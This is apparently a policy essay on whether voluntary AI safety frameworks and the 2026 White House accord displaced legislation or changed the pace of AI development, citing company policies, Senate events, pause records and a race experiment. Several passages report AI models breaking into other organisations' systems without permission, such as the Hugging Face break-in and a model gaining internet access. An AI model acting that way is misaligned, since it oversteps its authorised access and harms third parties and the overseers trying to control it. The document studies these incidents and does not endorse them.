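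In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared factories whose owners took part in Responsible Care with those whose owners did not, using figures on toxic releases that the American government began collecting after Bhopal. Members cleaned up no faster than other companies, and seem to have improved more slowly. They also tended to be dirtier to begin with. King and Lenox took this as a sign that self-regulation is hard to make work without explicit penalties, because a company can share in a programme's good name without doing the work.

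Responsible Care thus combined near-universal membership of the trade association with weak enforcement. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, a promise of that sort was enough to make many people lose interest in a strict law. But King and Lenox studied pollution, not legislation. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, adding rules on toxic emissions and chemical accidents, so the programme did not keep all new laws away. The new rules might have been tougher without Responsible Care, but no one can observe what Congress would have done if the chemical industry had promised nothing.

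### A bridge to regulation

The first large voluntary code for AI raises the same problem. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, protect them against theft and share information about risks. Eight more joined that September. The companies presented the code as a temporary measure, intending the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

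For a while events followed that plan. In October 2023, about three months after his administration negotiated the voluntary code, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results. The order imposed binding duties on some of the same subjects as the code, which counts against the idea that officials lose interest in rules once companies have made promises.

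However, a president can cancel an executive order at any time, and Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025. Congress had passed no law to take its place. The companies had kept their promises unevenly, and no regulator could enforce them.

Critics can argue that the commitments reduced pressure on Congress to regulate AI during 2023 and 2024, when concern about AI was high and the White House was open to regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint that companies had argued for voluntary measures in that period supports this view. But Congress also debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, so the commitments aren't needed to explain its failure to regulate AI. To show that they were to blame, one would have to identify legislators who would have supported a law but held back because of them.

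### The week of the accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary code that Gan compared with a binding research rule, is a better place to look for such legislators. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, the same day a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have given the government access to new models before their release. The timing alone does not show that the accord stopped the bill.

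Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reported on a July poll that found strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test of AI systems. Three years of voluntary codes and frameworks had evidently not satisfied the public. Demand for a law might have been even higher without them, but it was clearly still too high for politicians to ignore.

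A series of accidents followed. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by mid-September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

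Congress was still far from agreeing on AI regulation. Touchberry (2026) described lawmakers in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* as divided even within their own parties, although Democrats generally favoured heavier regulation. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating the bill with the best prospects. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Four days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation.

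The talks then stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) appeared before 5 a.m. on 29 September, hours before the companies signed anything. In it, Cruz and Klobuchar both said that negotiations were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any committee work on the bill would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

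Later that day, Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a separate bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that under the bill, an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

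Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote as long as no senator objects. Cruz objected, which blocked the bill. The outcome doesn't show how many senators supported it. Senators with little hope of passing a bill often use the procedure to put its opponents on record, and this bill was so new that it did not yet have a number.

Cruz objected that the bill would give too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also said that a federal law should deal with the growing "patchwork" of state laws and that Congress should not legislate in haste, and he described AI as a race with China. The reasons Roll Call reports do not include companies' promises to regulate themselves.

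### What the companies signed

Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House, and his administration released the accord later that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks for. First, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works, and third, an independent outside auditor should check it too. Fourth, a committee of independent board members should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes any problems.

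| | Warner's bill | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | A government board | The companies, at regular meetings |
| Who checks | The board, with access to models at least 45 days before release | An outside auditor |
| Duty to report incidents to the government | Yes, within 30 days or 72 hours | None announced |
| Legal force | Enforceable | "Morally binding", in Trump's words |

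Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon, which have both published safety frameworks, did not. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, gaps like these would have weakened the accord's effect considerably. But the respondents knew exactly what share of the industry had joined, whereas someone who reads that six AI giants have signed an agreement may assume that it covers every major company.

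The signatories and the administration described the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only "a start", which leaves room for a law. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, made a law sound less urgent by treating the accord as an accomplishment and crediting Trump's leadership for getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

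The text mentions a law only as a possibility ("Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps"), whereas the 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation arrived. A law that codified these steps would also be weaker than Warner's bill, because it would not give the government access to models before release.

### Would the bill have passed anyway?

The accord almost certainly did not keep a stricter law from passing that week, because it created none of the obstacles such a law faced. Talks on the bill most likely to pass had broken down before anyone signed the accord, and Cruz objected to Warner's bill before the White House released the text. Even without that objection, Warner's bill would have had to pass the House of Representatives and be signed by a president who opposed regulation.

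Cruz may have known that an agreement was coming, and legislators who expect a voluntary code can feel less pressure to pass a law even before the code appears. But the accord could be a result of opposition to regulation at least as much as a cause of it, since a president who doesn't want a law but faces public alarm about AI has good reason to ask companies for a promise.

The best evidence for displacement comes from the House Speaker, the Republican Mike Johnson, who attended the lunch and spoke to reporters afterwards. He praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its "robust internal controls", but did not commit to any legislation or describe what a future bill might contain. The Speaker largely decides which bills the House votes on, so it matters if an industry promise gives him a respectable reason to wait. His comments don't prove that he would have acted without the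 promise, because a politician who has already decided against a law will use whatever argument is available.

Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, saw the meeting as the start of a process. He suggested that companies could work out "self-imposed regs" they could operate within, perhaps with a certificate similar to the international standards for quality management. Legislators, including those in the states, could then learn from these. This resembles Hubinger's prediction that companies would act first and governments would turn their practices into law. The process would also produce a law based on what companies say they can accept.

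Several senators were unmoved by the promises. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for some of the largest stock market listings in history would restrain themselves at shareholders' expense. In a newspaper article that day, Hawley called for mandatory testing before release. Andy Kim, another Democrat, mentioned the companies' recent accidents and the steps some had taken to address them, but still supported the bill. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner had not given up on the bill.

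So the accord did not block this bill, but it may make later ones harder to pass. The events of one week in September can't show what Congress would have done if companies had never published a framework or signed a code. By then, politicians had heard the industry's promises for more than three years, and those promises may have shaped what Cruz, Johnson and Trump considered necessary.

### How company frameworks became law

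Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union acted without waiting for Congress. Williams and Freund note that all three built on company frameworks, as one would expect from Dana and Nadler's results. But two of the three had also considered much stricter rules.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required them to write a safety protocol much like a frontier safety framework. Such frameworks had existed for a year by then. They had not kept legislators from passing a strict bill, and had probably helped them write it.

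Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that voluntary promises had made the bill unnecessary. A year later he signed the milder SB 53.

New York followed a similar course. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul secured an agreement to bring it much closer to California's law. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

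The EU set binding duties first, in its AI Act, and independent experts drafted the Code of Practice afterwards. A company may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but the law still applies to it. A company that refuses to sign the White House accord faces no such binding duties.

| Rule | Main duties | What fell away |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Independent audits, which an earlier draft would have required from 2030 |
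| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models; most of the maximum fine |
| EU Code of Practice | Give the AI Office a framework and a report on each model; use outside evaluators, with exceptions; report serious incidents | Large-scale discrimination, as a risk that every company had to assess |

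In both American states, the provisions that survived were mostly ones that companies already had in their frameworks, while the ban on dangerous releases, which went beyond those frameworks, was dropped. Both voluntary standards and ordinary lobbying could explain this pattern. Voluntary standards would produce it if they help laws that copy them and hinder laws that exceed them. Lobbying would produce it because businesses usually resist the duties that would cost them most, whether or not they have signed a code, and technology companies and investors campaigned against both of the stricter bills. No comparable state passed AI laws without company frameworks already in place, so the effect of the standards is hard to separate from that of lobbying.

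OpenAI tried to use voluntary agreements as a substitute for state law, but California's legislators were not persuaded. In August 2025, while the state was still debating SB 53, the company asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains no general exemption of that kind.

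The state laws could still disappear. Cruz wants a federal law that deals with the patchwork of state AI laws, and according to Roll Call, he and the Trump administration have preferred to override them. If Congress replaced them with a law modelled on the accord, companies would no longer be legally required to report accidents to California and New York. A voluntary code would then have helped to remove existing laws, a more serious kind of displacement than any so far.

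The lack of a law can weaken voluntary standards too. When Karnofsky explained why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, he said that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund reply that if competition between companies is the problem, then by Anthropic's own reasoning it should be campaigning harder for rules that bind them all. They recognise that the political climate makes this difficult.

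Once a law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, they also have a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy includes a roadmap of safety goals that the company says are not hard commitments. Separating the two documents may be good legal practice, and it lets a company publish ambitious goals without risking a fine, but regulators can enforce only the document the company wrote to comply with the law.

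Of the three, only the EU code still requires companies to stop in some circumstances. Signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for this, subject to review by the AI Office. Neither American law requires a company to stop developing a model that fails the company's tests, unless the company has promised to do so in its framework.

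## Have safety frameworks slowed or sped up AI development?

Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The promise's history is the clearest test of whether a framework can slow development, because Anthropic was the first to make it, kept every version of the policy public and explained why it withdrew the promise.

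### How the pause would have worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed its 2023 models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic had to set up protections against theft before training such a model, and have experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it before releasing it.

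Staff had to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Staff aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model barely passed, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level. If a model failed and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, training had to stop until they were.

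Anthropic admitted that the higher levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs", and committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, though it hoped never to need one. When it announced the policy, it wrote that the prospect of a pause gave it a reason to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". On that account, a framework that worked perfectly might never slow development, because the safeguards would always be ready in time.

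After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and found four lapses, listed in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin, arguing that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. These are respectable reasons, but the changes also made the policy easier to comply with.

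### The threshold that Anthropic reached

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. It released the model with level 3 safeguards, as though the model had crossed the threshold for them. These included classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) later said that its safety policy had pushed it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, and that it had put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

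This is the best evidence that a threshold changed what Anthropic did, but the change was an added safeguard, and Anthropic did not describe any delay to the release. The rules still required effort. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected level 3 security to occupy roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. The policy also required Anthropic to pause training any model at least as capable as the one that needed this security until the security was in place.

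However, Anthropic had relaxed the security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The earlier version exempted the company only from stopping "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one exempted it from stopping any sophisticated insider, including any employee with lasting access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic argued that weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. But a stolen copy could be run without filters, so a single theft could also give many people access to an unguarded model. Anthropic has not shown whether it could have met the earlier standard in time.

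### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into a single year. Crossing the old threshold would not necessarily have caused a pause. Anthropic already had the required security, and the remaining requirement was a written case that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level.

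The larger change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. The research organisation RAND had described its own top standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

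Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added Karnofsky's argument that less careful rivals would take the lead if the company paused, but acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The company therefore withdrew its promise to pause before that promise had ever required it to.

The argument from impossibility is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic foresaw then that some safeguards might not exist when it needed them, and for that reason promised to pause. In 2026 it treated the same problem as a reason to remove the promise. Its finances had also moved in the opposite direction from the one it had promised. By October it had roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power, which would make a long pause very expensive.

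Williams and Freund give a better defence of the change. Because crossing a threshold could have severe consequences for Anthropic, the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit crossing one. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, which would not react the same way to a report in which the company admits high risk while defending a release.

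Anthropic kept its level 3 safeguards and now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no rule requires a pause. This leaves the decision to Anthropic's managers, who could always have paused without a policy.

### What companies may do if a rival is careless

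Each version of Anthropic's policy has addressed the possibility that a rival takes fewer precautions, though the wording has changed a good deal. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses it too.

| Framework | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | "a situation of extreme emergency", for instance if "a clearly bad actor" is about to cause a global catastrophe | "a substantial loosening of these restrictions as an emergency response" |
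| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass", a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | It will delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

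In 2023 Anthropic allowed an exception to its safety framework only for something like a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe. The fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". By 2025 it allowed an exception if a competitor was careless, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised that if it used this exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government for regulation.

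OpenAI's clause is narrower in two respects. It applies only once a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic's applies when a rival is on the way to building one. OpenAI also promised to first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last promise prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since each must stay above the other's level. But one careless company could still lower the standard for both, and OpenAI would judge whether its own conditions had been met. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

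Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others fell short. Under the 2026 rules, it starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if others do or if it is clearly ahead. It has also promised to match its competitors if all of them can make a strong case that their most capable models are safe. In a close race with at least one careless company, neither condition holds, so Anthropic has no duty to wait in the situation that worries its critics most.

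### What made companies stop

Companies sometimes held models back before frameworks existed. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and released it in stages until November. So when a company with a framework delays a model after 2023, the framework may not be the cause.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how hard it can be to separate the effect of a safety framework from the effect of a security incident. That summer, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research experiments where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then found signs that Astra, a different unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused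 AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It gave both the break-in and Astra as reasons. The dates suggest that the framework did not trigger the pause. OpenAI's wording implies that the two weeks were over by the 18th, so the pause would have begun by the 4th, before OpenAI decided on the 7th that Astra might have critical abilities. Managers may already have seen early warnings about Astra,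 but they had not yet formally applied the threshold.

The framework more plausibly caused what happened next. After its decision about Astra, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model used tools and applied its strictest security to all work involving the model. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August, though some had met the new requirements and continued.

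| Measure | Immediate reason | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages, 2019 | Managers feared misuse | No, none existed |
| Anthropic adds level 3 safeguards, May 2025 | It could not rule out a weapons threshold | Yes |
| OpenAI restricts research experiments, summer 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | No, an incident forced it |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August 2026 | Break-in and early signs from Astra | Partly at most |
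| OpenAI slows Astra's release and holds back much of the work on it, August 2026 | Possible "Critical" ability | Yes |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run, August 2026 | Managers wanted more evidence that models behave as intended | Not clearly |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | A research model gained limited internet access | No, an incident forced it |

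The September pause, which OpenAI described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, lasted 11 days, slightly less than the one in August. Both pauses were short, and in Gan's model, even a two-week stop by every company would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%. The release of GPT-6 Astra was not delayed long either, since people outside OpenAI were using it by October.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. With the same number of chips, it could therefore do about a sixth less of that work. OpenAI also reported that the stricter security came at great cost and delayed its research.

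Anthropic and several other developers added safeguards in 2025 because of the thresholds in their safety frameworks, but incidents or managers' judgment played a large part in most stoppages. Fortune describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. OpenAI's framework had existed in some form since 2023, but a break-in at another company prompted the pause.

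### Releases that followed looser rules

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or forbids. They concluded that OpenAI could follow the framework and still not be certain to reduce any risk. The company's safety advisers only make recommendations, and its leaders make the final decision. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows that a framework without guarantees can still influence those leaders, though they could have decided otherwise.

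Several companies have changed their rules shortly before or after a release.

| Change | Release | Would the earlier rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves the risk of mass persuasion out of its framework, 15 April 2025 | o3, the next day | Probably not, since earlier models had scored low enough for release |
| Anthropic exempts itself from stopping sophisticated insiders, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Possibly, if its security fell short |
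| xAI leaves its draft thresholds for cyberattacks out of its final framework, August 2025 | Grok 4, the month before | It did not, although Grok 4 had exceeded them |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February 2026 | Several stronger Claude models | Unknown, since it no longer tests against all the old thresholds |

OpenAI may also have tested o3 more hastily than earlier models. Days before its release, the Financial Times reported that the company had given some testers less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 got six months. Automated tests can do in hours what once took weeks, and OpenAI says it has built more of them. But testers discover some dangerous abilities only after long experimentation, which automated tests don't replace.

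A loosened rule doesn't prove that a release would otherwise have been late, because the company might have met the old rule with a little more work or decided that the rule was mistaken. No one has shown that the change brought a release forward in any of these cases. But the cases do show that companies can revise a framework when it might get in the way, which makes it a weak constraint on the pace of development.

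### A race in the laboratory

Anthropic's main argument for giving up its promise was that rivals would not wait. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each participant chose between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average game lasted nine rounds.

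The company in front at the end won 100 units of money, or half that in a tie. But a winner that had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The prize gave players a strong incentive to choose the unsafe option at least once. If both players are always safe in a nine-round game, they tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses the unsafe option once, that player finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4 units, while the cautious player gets 8.6. Even where the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe choice in nine brings only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the expected reward is still about 99 units.

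The final analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. Neither of the two preregistered hypotheses was supported. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

A further, unplanned analysis found that participants responded to their rivals' choices. When the race was level and participants had just chosen the safe option, their odds of choosing the unsafe one were 83% to 90% higher if their opponent had just chosen it. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option, this raises the chance to about 65%.

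The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% in one version of the analysis (barely statistically significant) and 21% in another (not significant). By contrast, among players who had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again.

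The experiment shows that people will take considerable risks in a race even when no safety standard has reassured them. Competition could therefore plausibly explain the pace of AI development without any help from frameworks, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the whole explanation. Every participant had a rival, so the researchers could not compare them with people who developed the technology alone. The game also had no investors or legislators for a framework to influence, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, paid for part of the work.

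To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled players who copy their opponent's last move. If two such players both start safely, or both start unsafely, they continue that way for the whole game. The comparison with Anthropic is rough, because Anthropic's lower starting level still includes serious safeguards. But if companies mostly copy each other, it matters a great deal whether a framework starts with a high level of safeguards and allows exceptions, or starts with a lower level and waits for other companies.

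### Why release dates prove little

AI companies have released stronger models at a faster rate since they began to publish safety frameworks. Funding and computing power also grew during this period, so the timing alone doesn't show that the frameworks sped up development.

Suppose a company needs ten times as much effective compute for each new generation of models. If its effective compute grows ninefold a year, a generation takes about 12.6 months. If new investment raises that growth to sixteenfold, a generation takes about 10 months. If a safety framework then adds a month of testing, the company releases a new generation about every 11 months, which is faster than before the investment but a month slower than it would be without the framework.

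Other figures could mislead in the opposite direction. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Most companies with a framework adopted it during that slowdown. Chip sales depend on factories and budgets, so the frameworks are very unlikely to have caused the slowdown, though a simple before-and-after comparison would make it look as if they had.

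AI systems now also help with the research, which makes the pace of development even harder to interpret. When Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026, its staff considered a case in which AI tools sped up progress dramatically but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold. The same kind of offset could completely hide a safety framework's effect, whether the framework sped up development or slowed it down.

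### Rules that cost little and rules that cost a lot

Critics can point out that companies have kept their safety rules when they were manageable and changed them when they might have become burdensome. Anthropic kept the level 3 safeguards, which it had found it could put in place without undue burden. Before reaching the levels where it expected to need a pause, it withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI reached its most serious threshold for the first time on 7 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that eleven days later the company was rewriting the framework that contained the threshold. OpenAI said that its models had outgrown the document and that it wanted broader safeguards, which may be true, but if a company can rewrite its limits as it reaches them, they bind it only for as long as it chooses.

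Defenders can reply that the frameworks changed companies' behavior well before the companies reached those limits. Anthropic built its classifiers to comply with its own policy, and some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. OpenAI had defined what counts as a critical ability more than a year before it suspected that Astra had one, so its staff did not have to begin by arguing about what would be too dangerous. Journalists could also hold the company to its public commitment. Companies might have taken some of these precautions anyway, to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment, but probably later and less consistently.

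Defenders of safety frameworks have the better evidence on safeguards. The frameworks' documented effects on speed are small and mostly delays. This evidence doesn't answer critics who mainly fear that frameworks reassure investors and legislators, because a list of pauses and releases doesn't show whether legislators would have passed more laws without the frameworks.

In August 2026, Anthropic came closest to using a safety document as a reason to continue development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's delay with Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. A few days later, Anthropic announced that its most capable models did not require a pause, provided that it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report. The report may have reassured some people who would otherwise have called for a pause. But Anthropic had already removed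 its duty to stop in February, so it did not need the report to permit it to continue.

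## What would count as evidence that AI safety standards speed up AI?

To find out whether Anthropic's 186-page report reassured anyone, a researcher would need to know what its readers would have thought without it. Hardly anyone has collected that kind of evidence about AI safety standards, so critics and defenders of the standards can each interpret almost any outcome as support for their view. If a company releases a model soon after publishing a framework, critics can say the framework shielded it from criticism, and defenders can say it would have released the model anyway. If the company delays the model, defenders can credit the framework, and critics can say the delay was too short to matter. A useful test requires both sides to say in advance what they expect to see and what would change their minds.

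### Predictions that could fail

| Route | Outcome to measure | Comparison to make | What a real effect would look like | What would look the same without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | How capable a model the company plans to release, and how long it plans to test it | The company's plans before and after staff learn that a new safeguard works | Managers bring the release forward or cut tests because they trust the safeguard | A rival's launch or cheaper computing power leads to the same change |
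| Legitimacy, with recruits and customers | Job applications and signed contracts | People who see an advert that mentions the framework, and people who see one that doesn't | More people say yes, including some who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI | People move from one AI company to another, and the industry doesn't grow |
| Legitimacy, with investors | How much money investors offer, and on what terms | Investors who read a prospectus with the framework, and investors who read one without it | They offer more, and the company uses it to develop models faster | Fast-growing revenue attracts the same money |
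| Displacement of law | Support for a named law, and the reasons legislators give | People who have just read about a voluntary code, and people who have not | Legislators who had backed a strict law drop it because of the code | Legislators who had always opposed the law cite the code as an excuse |

Each prediction could turn out to be wrong. Staff might learn that a safeguard works and not change their plans, or voters might read about a code and want a strict law just as much as before.

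The predictions also need to include effect sizes. By the break-even formula, a study that can't detect an acceleration below 20% can't show that a standard has a net benefit if it cuts the harm from each model by only 5%, but even a crude study could be reassuring about a standard that cuts the harm by half. Researchers therefore need at least a rough estimate of how much a standard reduces harm before they can decide how precisely to measure its side effects.

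### Why it is hard to compare companies

Most of the naloxone studies used difference-in-differences. That design would be harder to apply to companies with and without a framework, because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, compared with fifty states in the naloxone research.

Suppose that of four comparable labs, A, B, C and D, only A and B adopt a framework. Over the next year, A shortens the time between its major models by 5 months, B by 4, C by 2 and D by 1. The adopters' average reduction is 3 months larger than the other labs'. A permutation test checks how unusual that difference is by reshuffling which labs count as adopters and recalculating the difference each time.

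| Labs that count as adopters | Difference in average improvement, in months |
|---|---|
| A and B (the real adopters) | 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 |
| A and C | 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 |
| A and D | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| B and C | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| B and D | 2.5 − 3.5 = −1 |
| C and D | 1.5 − 4.5 = −3 |

The p-value is the share of these arrangements with a difference at least as large as the real one. Here it is 1/6, or about 17%, while researchers usually want 5% or less. It would still be 1/6 if A and B had improved by five years, because there are only six ways to choose two labs from four. With three adopters among six labs, there are twenty arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 5%. The p-value is that low only if every adopter speeds up more than every non-adopter.

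These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks only for acceleration. Testing whether standards slow development as well requires a two-sided test, which doubles the p-value under the definition in Hagemann's *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018), so the lowest possible values become 1/3 and 1/10. In simulations, Hagemann found that this kind of test performed well with as few as three groups on each side, but those groups were large, and a lab that releases a few major models a year provides very little data.

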